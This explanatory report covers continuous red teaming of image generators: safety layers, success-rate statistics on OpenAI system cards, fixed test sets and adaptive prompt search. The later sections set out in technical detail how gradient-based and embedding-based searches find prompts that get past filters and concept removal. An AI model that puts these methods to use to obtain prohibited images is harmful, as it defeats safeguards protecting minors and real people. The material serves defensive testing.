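# Continuous red teaming of image generators with automated prompt search

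## What protects an image generator, and what it means to test it repeatedly

An image generator is a program that turns a written request (a prompt) into a picture. Companies that offer one to the public forbid certain pictures, including sexual images of minors and deceptive images of real people, and enforce the ban with safety mechanisms. These can be filters on prompts, training of the model itself or checks on the finished image. Red teaming, a practice from cybersecurity, means deliberately trying to make such a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Chin and colleagues, who applied it to image generators early on in *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), stressed that a red teamer's perspective differs from an attacker's because the organisation uses the findings to improve its defences.

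Continuous red teaming repeats the attempt on a schedule and after changes to the system, and the results guide fixes and later tests. Doing this by hand is slow, and OpenAI's customers were making 4 billion images a week by November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million images occurs about 4,000 times a week. Researchers have therefore automated much of the work with prompt search, a loop that proposes prompts, scores the resulting images and uses the scores to choose the next prompts.

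### One request through a commercial system

Suppose a user uploads a photograph to ChatGPT and asks it to change the image. The steps below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* of 8 September 2026. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model.

Before the request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies, and the system refuses it if it appears to break them. A request that passes goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, which checks the written instruction and the uploaded photograph, both separately and together. Checking them together matters for editing, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can produce a prohibited picture.

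The image model then draws the picture. This model has some protection of its own, because OpenAI filters explicit material out of the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a further measure for "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a bad request into a safe picture. A tester may therefore receive a different image from the one requested, which counts as a success for the safety training even though no filter blocked anything.

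Finally, the safety reasoning model checks the finished image, and the system withholds the image if it violates policy. For biological misuse, OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to review conversations afterwards, and suspends some accounts.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company White Circle, describes the same combination of prompt classifiers, output moderation and safety-trained models in Google's Nano Banana 2 and in OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2.

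An outsider receives only a picture or a refusal, and cannot always tell which layer caused a refusal. OpenAI can score its prompt layer and its image layer separately, and did so in April. The interface that Kharlapenko and colleagues used for the GPT-Image models had two moderation levels, a stricter default called "auto" and a much more permissive one called "low", so a test result that omits the setting is hard to interpret.

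### What a downloaded model lacks

Some developers publish a model's weights, its trained parameters, so that anyone can run it on their own computer. In the ChatGPT example, OpenAI runs the prompt, upload and output checks as components separate from its image model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets similar checks only if the developer supplies them, and can usually switch them off.

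Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, came with little protection. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reverse-engineered its filter from the public code. After the model generated an image, the filter converted it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared this with 17 stored embeddings of forbidden concepts. If the similarity to any of them exceeded a preset threshold, the user got a black square. Three more stored embeddings, all for depictions of children, made the thresholds stricter when an image was similar to them. All 17 forbidden concepts were sexual, so the filter didn't block violence or gore. Stable Diffusion had no prompt filter, and anyone running the public code could remove the image filter because it was a separate step.

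Any protection the developer trained into the weights is included in every copy of them. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) separates methods that detect bad content with a checker from methods that remove the model's tendency to draw it. In the strict sense, concept removal alters the trained model so that it no longer draws a given kind of content. Some removal methods instead steer the model while it draws. Like a checker, this steering is extra code that a user can omit.

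Kharlapenko and colleagues encountered this gap when they wanted a realistic target on their own machines, so they attached OpenAI's moderation to the input and output of FLUX.2-klein-9B, an open-weight model. An organisation that builds a product on downloaded weights has to do something similar, and its tests then apply to the combination it has assembled. Somebody else's results for the bare model are weak evidence about that combination.

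### Judges, success rates and access

The judge in a test is the classifier or vision-language model (a model that reads images as well as text) that decides whether an image breaks the rules. For its April evaluation, OpenAI used a grader that judged each image ten times and took the consensus. Two measures of a judge's quality are precision, the share of flagged images that are real violations, and recall, the share of real violations that the judge flags. Judges wrongly flag images and miss violations often enough that results from a judge whose accuracy has not been checked deserve suspicion.

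The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a prohibited image. Everything depends on what counts as an attempt. In *RISE* each prompt goes to the generator three times, because the same prompt produces a different image each time, and the prompt counts as successful if at least one image scores at or above a threshold *t*. With *N* prompts, and *s(p)* for the highest score among the three images from prompt *p*, the rate is

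ASR@*t* = (number of prompts with *s(p)* ≥ *t*) / *N*.

The measured success rate depends on whether one counts prompts or images. When Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored one run of an earlier tool, 6.7 per cent of its prompts had succeeded but only 2.9 per cent of its images. The rate also depends on where in the system one counts. In OpenAI's April test of the standard mode, the model drew a violating image in 22 per cent of cases, but the image would have got past the filters to a user in under 1 per cent.

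White-box testing uses the model's internals, such as its parameters, while black-box testing uses only its outputs. In practice, only the owner of a hosted commercial service can do white-box testing on it, so everyone else has to send prompts and examine the outputs.

### The search loop

Before a search starts, the testers choose a rule to test, a judge for that rule and a maximum number of requests. The loop then runs as follows.

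1. Propose: a prompt writer, often a language model, produces candidate prompts.
2. Generate: the testers' software sends each candidate to the image generator, several times if the budget allows.
3. Judge: the judge scores each returned image against the rule. A refusal earns nothing.
4. Keep or discard: the software keeps the candidates with the best scores and drops the rest.
5. Propose again: the prompt writer uses the kept candidates and their scores to produce new ones, and the loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

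The tools differ mainly in how they carry out each step. Some rewrite individual prompts, while *RISE* improves general instructions for writing prompts. Its main phase allows 2,500 requests per run, or roughly 830 prompts at three images each. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) describes a hybrid in which people write the starting prompts and software expands them.

Testing must score the image as well as the text, because a prompt that reads innocently can still produce a prohibited image. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) focuses on this problem. Its search tool needs only black-box access, and its judge scores the prompt and the image together.

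The loop learns from differences in score, so if every candidate scores zero, step 4 has no basis for choosing between them and the search becomes little better than guessing. Kharlapenko and colleagues saw this when they trained earlier tools directly against a strict filter, because successes were too rare for the tools to learn from. Partly for this reason, their own judging criteria give partial credit to near misses. When a search finds nothing, the defence may be strong, or the search may never have had any score differences to learn from.

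The automated loop is fairly recent. In October 2022, an external study of Stable Diffusion's filter by Rando and colleagues relied largely on hand-written examples and code analysis. They noted that the filter was added to the code only three days before the model's public release, and they asked for a public, regularly updated record of known failures, like the vulnerability lists used in computer security. *Prompting4Debugging* introduced an automated white-box search in September 2023, and a month later *Ring-A-Bell!* criticised its dependence on access to the model's internals. By 2026 researchers were running black-box searches against current commercial services.

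### Fixed or adaptive, once or repeatedly

"Continuous" and "adaptive" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Testing is continuous if testers repeat it over time. It is adaptive if the next prompt depends on how the system responded to earlier ones, rather than coming from a fixed list chosen in advance. Both fixed and adaptive tests can be run once or repeatedly.

The simplest test runs a fixed list of prompts once. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 prompts released with DREAM, an earlier tool, on DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2. By the judge's count, 0.8 per cent got through on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. This test was not adaptive, because nothing DALL·E 3 returned could change the list, although software had earlier optimised the prompts against an older model.

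A fixed list can also be run repeatedly. For the image generator built into GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) turned thousands of manual red-teaming conversations into an automated test it could rerun. In its September 2026 evaluation, OpenAI tested the older Images 2.0 and the new 2.5 models on "a fixed adversarial test set".

*RISE* is an adaptive test done once. Its search adjusts to each target as it runs, but the published rates describe the services during the study and don't reflect later changes by vendors.

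Continuous red teaming is the remaining combination, testing that is both adaptive and repeated. For example, a company might start a new search every week and after each release, send confirmed failures to its engineers, and then search again around the repair. Neither of the two OpenAI cards from 2026 describes this kind of prompt search. They report tests on prepared prompts and continuing monitoring of real use, which is valuable but detects failures only after users have found them.

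Re-running an old list of prompts every week does not qualify as continuous red teaming, because it doesn't test prompts outside the list. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts produce prohibited images in the first week, and the engineers adjust the filter until it blocks all 50. The test then finds no prohibited images in week two, and still finds none in week ten. The filter may have improved broadly, or it may only recognise those 50 wordings, and re-running the list cannot show which. This is a practical concern because Kharlapenko and colleagues report that vendors often patch human-written prompts that used to work.

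The old list is still useful for comparing two versions of a system fairly, because both can be tested on exactly the same prompts. This is hard to do with a search, which tries different prompts on each version. Teams therefore keep a regression set, a collection of past failures that they re-run after each change to check that they stay fixed. A continuous programme needs both a regression set and new searches.

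### What makes an old result obsolete

A new model is the clearest case. OpenAI released Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, Images 2.5 twenty weeks later, and Images 2.6 about eight weeks after that, on 4 November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for 2.6, so the company did not rely on its September evaluation for the newer product. Sometimes the tested model is withdrawn. OpenAI removed DALL·E 3 from its developer interface on 12 May 2026, according to Notebookcheck, but *RISE*, which reports results on that model, did not come out until September. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 1 December as the removal date for older GPT Image models.

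A filter threshold can also change while the model stays the same. In their FLUX.2 set-up, Kharlapenko and colleagues changed only the score at which output moderation blocks an image, from a permissive 0.85 to a strict 0.05. Two tools trained at the permissive setting produced violations in 8.3 and 13 per cent of images there, but none at the strict setting. Those attacks did not carry over, but others might still succeed at the strict setting. The opposite change is more worrying for an owner, because loosening a filter to reduce complaints about wrongly blocked requests can invalidate an earlier clean result.

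Policies also change, so the same picture can later get a different verdict. While testing Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to assess images made from prompts about dangerous substances. The expert found a few accurate enough that they might help a novice, and OpenAI wrote a new version of its biological safety policy specifically for images. A test set built around nudity and violence would have missed such pictures. *From Seed to Harvest* argues that "safety" should reflect diverse social values, which requires continuing work with the public rather than a static definition.

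New features give users ways to produce images that earlier tests did not cover, so each feature needs its own test cases. A test that uses only text prompts does not exercise the checks on uploaded photographs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced sketch input, and version 2.6 added animated GIFs and, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026), the ability to keep reference images for later use. Tests of animated GIFs, for instance, need to establish whether the output check examines every frame.

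User habits can change even if the software stays the same. A fashion for some kind of edit can bring large numbers of requests that the system's testers never thought of. Features such as prompt sharing in Images 2.5 can speed this up, because a wording that happens to get past the filters may spread well beyond the person who found it.

The owner of a system knows when it has released a model or rewritten a policy, and can test then. But users' habits change without notice, and a business that rents the generator through an interface may not be told about a new threshold. These unannounced changes are the reason to test on a schedule as well as after known changes.

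## What fixed sets of test prompts measure

A fixed test set is the easiest test to repeat on a schedule, and its result is usually a single percentage. How to interpret that percentage depends heavily on who chose the prompts and what it is a percentage of.

### How researchers build a list

One widely used early list is Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt introduced it in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) because the equivalent list for language models contained text that didn't describe anything one could draw. I2P has 4,703 prompts from real users of Stable Diffusion, covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Each prompt is listed with its probability of producing an inappropriate image, estimated from pictures that Stable Diffusion made from it.

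*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) used I2P to compare several models and reported both the probability that an image is inappropriate and the expected score of the worst result among 25 prompts. The second measure is closer to the experience of someone who keeps trying. The two can diverge. Both mitigation methods in the study strongly reduced inappropriate content on every model, but a few outlier prompts still produced it often and raised the worst-case score.

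I2P is a weaker test of a service that has filters. Users first typed these prompts into a service with no input filter, so many of the prompts name the forbidden content outright. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) found that the prompt filter of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, would have blocked 34 per cent of them. Only about 1,100 prompts both passed the filter and had at least a 50 per cent chance of producing an inappropriate image.

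I2P's labels have problems too. For *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), Jin, Weng and colleagues had people relabel all of I2P. The annotators judged 36.3 per cent of the prompts to be safe or irrelevant to image safety. They put another 35.1 per cent under copyright, which is not an I2P category, and 10.2 per cent under disinformation. That left 862 prompts, about 18 per cent, for violence, sexual content and other subjects close to I2P's own categories. *PromptGuard* (2025) also reports wrong labels, and leaves out I2P's sexual prompts because of their low quality. Some of the disagreement may arise because I2P's probabilities describe images, whereas the annotators labelled prompts. Even so, a model can look fairly safe on I2P because many of the prompts contain no request for forbidden content.

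Jin and colleagues started their own list with 8,797 supposedly harmful prompts from I2P, online forums and several research collections, and kept 3,750 after human annotation. They added 2,000 prompts that an earlier project had designed to get past filters, and 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. Without the harmless ones, a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. GPT-4o, used as a prompt filter, caught 90.8 per cent of the bad prompts but also blocked 54.8 per cent of the harmless ones. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, with a few worked examples in its instructions, caught 76.6 per cent and wrongly blocked 6.7 per cent. A simple keyword filter wrongly blocked fewer than 2 per cent but caught only 15.6 per cent of the bad prompts.

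The same project built a fixed set of images for testing output checks, with 6,000 harmless pictures and 5,439 violating ones from ten models. GPT-4o did best, catching 86.4 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagging 2.9 per cent of the harmless pictures. OpenAI's general-purpose moderation tool caught 4 per cent of the violations. In April 2026, OpenAI similarly tested its biological-safety monitor on 772 images. It published no rates, saying only that precision and recall were comparable to those of its text systems.

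Jin and colleagues then tested complete systems, each with a prompt filter, an open-weight image model and an image filter. They rewrote 400 prompts with five published attack methods. With one method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57 per cent of the rewritten prompts got an image past both filters, but the judge found a harmful image for only 8.25 per cent, and human checkers confirmed 8 per cent. A test that counted every returned image as a failure would therefore have reported about seven times as many failures as the judge found.

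### Two percentages from one run

OpenAI's April test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a good one to work through, because the company published counts as well as percentages. OpenAI sent 3,112 prompts, all designed to provoke violations, to the model's standard mode. It let the model draw every picture and then checked which ones each filter would have stopped. The grader judged 685 of the 3,112 images to violate policy. The image filter would have caught 598 of those and the prompt filter 529, with a large overlap. Some subtraction gives the full breakdown:

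| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| No violation | 2,427 |
| Violation that both filters catch | 469 |
| Violation that only the image filter catches | 129 |
| Violation that only the prompt filter catches | 60 |
| Violation that neither filter catches | 27 |
| Total | 3,112 |

Together the filters caught 658 of the 685 violations. The detection rate, or recall, is therefore

658 / 685 = 96.1 per cent.

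The safe-output rate counts every image that either broke no rule or would have been stopped by a filter:

(2,427 + 658) / 3,112 = 99.1 per cent.

The same 27 misses are 3.9 per cent of the violations and 0.87 per cent of all the images. With so few misses, neither figure is very precise. Treating the images as independent trials gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 94 to 97 per cent for the detection rate.

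The safe-output rate says little about the filters, because most of the images needed no filtering. With every filter switched off, it would still have been 78 per cent. In general, if a model draws a violating image for a share *v* of prompts and the filters catch a share *r* of those, the share of unsafe images that get through is

*v* × (1 − *r*).

A developer can lower this number by improving the filters or by training the model to produce fewer unsafe images. In "thinking" mode, which has extra safety training, OpenAI found violations in 6.7 per cent of images. The filters caught 87.5 per cent of these, a clearly lower share than in standard mode, but safe output still came to 99.2 per cent. Perhaps the violations that remain after the training are subtle ones that are also harder for filters to detect. The first run in this mode produced so few violations that OpenAI had to repeat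 the prompts, so the 6,944 images come from the same 3,112 requests.

The breakdown also helps show how much a second filter adds. In standard mode, the prompt filter caught 78 per cent of the violations that the image filter caught, but 69 per cent of those that the image filter missed. The second figure is based on only 87 images, so the difference is weak evidence that the two filters tend to miss the same violations. If they do, multiplying their separate miss rates would underestimate how many violations get past both.

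None of these rates applies to ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the prompts to provoke violations. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 0.87 per cent by the 4 billion images its customers make each week. The published results also include no harmless requests, so they do not measure over-refusal.

### The same prompts on two models

In September, OpenAI ran the two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, on the same prompts as Images 2.0. Violating images got through for 1.09 per cent of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41 per cent with Flare and 1.64 per cent with Images 2.0.

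To see whether such gaps could be chance, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired results. Prompts on which both models fail, or neither does, cannot tell the models apart, so the test leaves them out. Suppose that *b* prompts fail only on the old model and *c* only on the new one. If the models were equally safe, each of these *n* = *b* + *c* prompts would be as likely to land on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. With *m* for the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to pick *i* items from *n*, the probability of a split at least this lopsided is

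*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ,

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. By convention, a result with *p* below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

OpenAI gives failure rates for sexual content of 0.52 per cent for Sunburst, 1.04 per cent for Flare and 2.07 per cent for Images 2.0. The simplest counts that fit these rates are 1, 2 and 4 failures among 193 prompts, and the other percentages for sexual content also fit a total of 193. These counts are inferred from rounded percentages, and OpenAI has not confirmed them.

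On those counts Sunburst failed a quarter as often as the old model, but the difference is not close to significant. If its one failure was on a prompt that also defeated Images 2.0, then *b* = 3, *c* = 0 and *p* = 0.25. If it was on a different prompt, then *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.375. Even a new model with no failures would have given only *p* = 0.125. The fewest changes that can bring *p* below 0.05 is six, all in the same direction.

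OpenAI reports no significant difference in unsafe images shown, either overall or in any policy area. The significant changes were in how the systems reached a safe result. Sunburst drew a safe picture for 77.0 per cent of prompts and Flare for 79.4 per cent, against 75.2 per cent for Images 2.0, so the filters had less to block. Twelve of OpenAI's 60 comparisons were significant. OpenAI did not correct for multiple comparisons, and about three would be significant by chance if nothing had changed.

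Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing was the only area in which both new models, Sunburst and Flare, let through more violations than Images 2.0. The rates were 2.86 per cent for Sunburst, 3.27 per cent for Flare and 2.45 per cent for Images 2.0. OpenAI correctly describes the minor regressions in its results as not statistically significant, but the percentages imply that this area had only about 245 prompts, with six to eight failures per model. A test of that size would miss a moderate regression.

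### What zero failures can rule out

On extremism prompts, OpenAI reports a failure rate of 0.00 per cent for both new models and 2.56 per cent for the old one. The old model's rate fits one failure in 39 prompts, though this count is also inferred. A system that fails fairly often can still pass all 39 prompts.

To find out how often, let *q* be the true failure rate and treat the prompts as independent trials. The chance of no failures in 39 is (1 − *q*)³⁹. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

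(1 − *q*)³⁹ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 0.074.

A clean result on 39 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. It therefore takes about 300 clean trials to support a claim of less than 1 per cent, about 3,000 for less than 0.1 per cent, and about 3 million for less than one in a million.

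The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because prompts in a test set are often variations on a few ideas. If 39 prompts contain only ten distinct ideas, the effective number of trials may be much closer to ten, and zero failures in ten trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent.

### Results from three system cards

OpenAI has published a test of this kind with three successive versions. The November figures below come from Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report on the Images 2.6 system card.

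| System card | Model | Prompts | Unsafe images that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Images 2.0, standard mode | 3,112 | 0.87% |
| September 2026 | Images 2.0 | not stated | 1.64% |
| September 2026 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | not stated | 1.09% |
| September 2026 | Images 2.5 Flare | not stated | 1.41% |
| November 2026 | Images 2.6 Sunburst | 3,077 | 1.72% |
| November 2026 | Images 2.6 Flare | 3,077 | 2.14% |

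Images 2.0 appears twice, and its failure rate nearly doubles between April and September. The September percentages would fit 3,112 prompts, with 34, 44 and 51 failures, but they would also fit many other totals. If the number of prompts was similar, chance would not easily explain the rise from 27 failures to about 51. A change in the prompts, the grader, the safeguards or the mode of Images 2.0 tested could account for it. OpenAI does not say whether it changed the first three or which mode served as the baseline, so outsiders cannot tell what caused the rise.

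September's failure rates also cannot be compared directly with November's, because only a comparison within a single test can show whether the product got worse. Sunburst's rate seems to have risen by more than half, from 1.09 to 1.72 per cent, but the two tests differ in size, since no whole number of failures out of 3,077 gives 1.09 per cent. OpenAI also compared the new models with their 2.5 counterparts and, according to Arab 48, found no significant overall difference, though Arab 48 does not give the rates for 2.5 in that test.

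### Prompts outside the list

A fixed list of prompts makes paired statistics possible, and a published list also lets outsiders compare rival companies. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52 per cent on a list called T2ISafety, against 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. These rates are informative only for comparing the two models with each other. They can't be compared with OpenAI's 99 per cent, which was measured on different prompts.

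Fixed lists are also cheap to run, and testers can send all the prompts at once and know the cost beforehand. They are good at catching large regressions, a property that regression sets rely on. If a faulty update doubled a failure rate of 1 or 2 per cent, a paired test on 3,000 prompts would almost certainly detect it, and the engineers would know which prompts had begun to fail.

A single list that covers every policy has few prompts for each one. OpenAI's September test seems to have had about 193 prompts for sexual content, while the main phase of one *RISE* run uses all 2,500 of its requests to test for nudity.

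A longer list would narrow the confidence intervals, but those intervals apply only to prompts chosen in the same way as the ones on the list. People who want a prohibited picture instead keep reusing whichever prompts work and drop the rest. Suppose a safety mechanism has a gap that affects one request in 100,000. A random list of 3,000 prompts has about a 3 per cent chance of including any request the gap affects. But a user who finds the gap can keep exploiting it, and the failure rate for that user will be close to 100 per cent.

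Altered versions of benchmark prompts can defeat protections that stop the originals, and a fixed list and a search can give conflicting results for the same product. On OpenAI's list, Flare failed less often than Images 2.0 on sexual content, but White Circle's adaptive search succeeded more often against Flare than against GPT-Image-2 (7.8 against 3.3 per cent), according to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*. Both results can be correct, though OpenAI's list was too small to settle which model was safer, with only two inferred failures for Flare and four for Images 2.0.

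A fixed list also omits whatever its makers did not think of or could not have tested at the time. Images 2.6 can produce animated GIFs, and Arab 48 reports OpenAI's warning that the movement or the order of the frames may be a violation even if each frame is acceptable by itself. An output check that examined each frame separately could miss such a violation. OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but conceded that violations involving motion remain hard to detect. Arab 48 describes the 3,077-prompt test as an evaluation of images and gives no separate failure rate for GIFs.

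## Prompt search that uses the model's internals

A prompt search can look for gaps that a fixed list of prompts misses. An outsider learns little from the search if every picture is harmless, but a developer who has the model's weights can search much more directly. The developer can calculate how a small change to each part of the prompt would alter the model's predictions, and can use this to tell that the search is getting closer well before a prohibited picture appears. The result is called a gradient, and a search that follows it is gradient-based.

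Three tools for testing protected image models appeared in September and October 2023. Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk use gradients from the protected model, while Ring-A-Bell needs much less access to it. All three date from the era of early Stable Diffusion models, but researchers still use them to test new concept removal methods.

### What a diffusion model predicts

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to predict the random noise that is added to pictures during training. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it. It works on a compressed version of the picture called a latent, which a decoder expands into the full picture at the end.

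The prompt has an influence at every step. A text encoder converts its tokens (words or parts of words) into embeddings, and the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. As *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, the generator then combines the two predictions. In the usual form,

guided prediction = ε(zₜ, ∅) + ω × [ε(zₜ, P) − ε(zₜ, ∅)].

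Here ε is the model's noise prediction, zₜ is the noisy latent at step t, P is the prompt and ∅ is an empty prompt. The guidance scale ω sets how strongly the prompt affects the image. At 7.5, the default in the *Prompting4Debugging* experiments, the generator multiplies the difference between its noise predictions with P and with ∅ by 7.5.

Some protections change this sum. Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts an extra term representing unsafe content. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) instead retrains the weights so that a prompt naming a concept no longer produces it, so ESD is concept removal in the strict sense.

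### How Prompting4Debugging searches

The tool needs the protected model and an unprotected counterpart. The unprotected model first draws a prohibited picture from a known prompt P. The software compresses the picture into a latent and adds the amount of noise that belongs to some step t, which gives zₜ. Both models then predict the noise in zₜ, the unprotected one with P and the protected one with a new prompt Q. The search tries to make this quantity small:

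L = ‖ε(zₜ, W(P), t) − ε′(zₜ, Q, t)‖²

- ε and ε′ are the noise predictions of the unprotected and the protected model, whose weights stay fixed.
- W is the text encoder, so W(P) is the embedding of the original prompt.
- Q is the list of token embeddings that make up the new prompt.
- ‖ … ‖² means the sum of the squared differences between the two predictions.

If the protected model predicts the same noise as the unprotected one, it should remove the same noise and end up with a similar picture. The search can also reduce L even while every finished picture is harmless.

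Gradients call for small, continuous changes, but a prompt has to consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The software therefore keeps a second list of embeddings, C, which can take any values. At each update it replaces every embedding in C with the nearest one in the vocabulary, which gives Q. It calculates the gradient at Q but applies the correction to C:

C ← C − γ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to Q, and γ sets the size of the correction. Small corrections build up in C until one of its embeddings lies closer to a different token, and then that token in Q changes. At the end, the software looks up the text for each token in Q.

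A close match at one step does not guarantee a matching picture, so the software draws a picture after every 50 of the 3,000 updates for each prompt and keeps the prompt whose picture is most like the original. One variant of the tool builds a 16-token prompt from scratch, while the other adds adjustable tokens to the original prompt.

### Altered versions of "safe" prompts

Chin and colleagues took their nudity prompts from the I2P benchmark. They generated three pictures per prompt with both the unprotected and the protected model, and kept only the prompts for which the unprotected model drew a prohibited picture and the protected model did not. Each search therefore started from a prompt on which the protection had worked. A prompt counted as a failure of the protection if any of three new pictures was prohibited.

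| Protection | Prompts kept | Random tokens added | Optimised tokens added | Either variant of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 361 | 14% | 47% | 67% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, "Max" setting | 204 | 23% | 39% | 53% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, "Strong" setting | 112 | 23% | 38% | 55% |
| Negative prompts | 209 | 18% | 20% | 41% |

Negative prompts are a built-in way to tell Stable Diffusion what to leave out. The paper's main finding is that around half of the prompts counted as safe could be altered to defeat protections. This figure comes from the last column, where the results are based on two searches and six pictures for each original prompt.

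Comparing random with optimised tokens is the fairest way to measure what the optimisation adds, since both had three pictures per prompt. Optimisation more than tripled the failures against ESD but made almost no difference against negative prompts. The random column also shows a weakness in the benchmark, because roughly one "safe" prompt in five failed after a change that involved no search.

The result for negative prompts also shows that a search can miss a defence's weaknesses when the defence is on. When the researchers switched this protection off during the search and back on for the test, the rate for added tokens rose from 20 to 32 per cent. For Safe Latent Diffusion's "Max" setting, the same change raised the rate for prompts built from scratch from 26 to 41 per cent. A developer whose white-box search finds little should therefore repeat it with such a protection switched off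 until the test.

The failures were mostly real. People checked every image that the software had flagged, and for nudity they rejected between 1 and 8 per cent of the flagged images from the tool's prompts. They did not look for violations that the software had missed. The prompts that the tool found also tended to work with other random seeds, which change the initial noise. On average, a prompt still worked with more than seven of ten new seeds.

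Access to the internals saved time too. Chin and colleagues adapted an existing black-box method for comparison and found that it took three to five hours per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for their own tool on two graphics processors. In a trial of ten prompts against ESD, their tool succeeded with nine and the black-box method with one. Against negative prompts, their tool succeeded with three and the black-box method with four. Even their tool would take five to seven and a half days to run through the 361 ESD prompts once on that hardware, so a weekly programme would have to test a sample of the prompts or use more processors.

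### UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell

| Tool | What it needs | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| *Prompting4Debugging* | The protected model and an unprotected counterpart | Agreement between the two models' noise predictions |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | The protected model and a picture of the removed content | How well the protected model predicts noise added to that picture |
| Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder | Closeness of the prompt's embedding to one shifted towards the forbidden concept |

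Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, which does without the unprotected model. It adds known noise n to the target picture, which gives xₜ, and adjusts the prompt Q to minimise the average over steps and noise samples of

‖n − ε′(xₜ, Q, t)‖².

A diffusion model predicts the noise in a picture better when the prompt describes the picture well. In effect, the search finds the text that works best as a description of the removed content for the protected model.

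The results for everyday objects are the easiest to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues also give the failure rate without a search. After ESD removed churches from a model, 14 per cent of 50 unaltered prompts still produced one, and UnlearnDiffAtk raised this to 60 per cent. For garbage trucks, the rate rose from 2 to 24 per cent. *Prompting4Debugging* did slightly worse on both, at 56 and 20 per cent, and took about 44 minutes per prompt, compared with 31 for UnlearnDiffAtk. UnlearnDiffAtk's 76 per cent success rate for nudity on ESD is not comparable with the 67 per cent in the earlier table, because it includes prompts that produced nudity without being altered.

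Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts without querying the protected model. According to *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, it takes pairs of prompts that differ only in the forbidden concept and averages the differences between their embeddings. It adds a multiple of this average to the embedding of an ordinary test prompt, then searches for a string of tokens whose embedding is close to the result. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates candidates instead of following a gradient. Ring-A-Bell can therefore prepare its prompts offline and send the same ones to any model, but it cannot adjust them to a particular defence.

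### Newer removal methods and newer models

Concept removal became stronger over two years of work but remained incomplete. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven removal methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. They distinguish a model that has lost a concept from one that steers away from it. With plain prompts, models treated with one of these methods, UCE, produced the removed concept in 4 per cent of pictures. UnlearnDiffAtk raised this to 27 per cent, and Textual Inversion, which searches for an embedding without needing to turn it back into words, raised it to 71 per cent.

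Users cannot type such an embedding into a prompt box, so the 71 per cent is better evidence of what the model can still draw than of what a user could obtain. It may also overstate what the model can draw, because Textual Inversion was invented to teach a generator new subjects from a few example pictures and may supply some of the content itself.

The more thorough methods resisted attacks better but did more damage to the model's other pictures. STEREO, which trains a model against prompts found by a search, held UnlearnDiffAtk to a 4 per cent success rate. But a classifier recognised unrelated subjects in only 53 per cent of its pictures, against 75 per cent for UCE. When the original model drew the first 10 of 50 steps and the STEREO model finished the picture, the removed concept came back in 21 per cent of cases. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain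 Functional Localization* (2026) found a similar trade-off on Stable Diffusion 3, where the method with the highest removal rate also seriously damaged general image quality. A test that reports only removal would give such a method a high score despite the damage.

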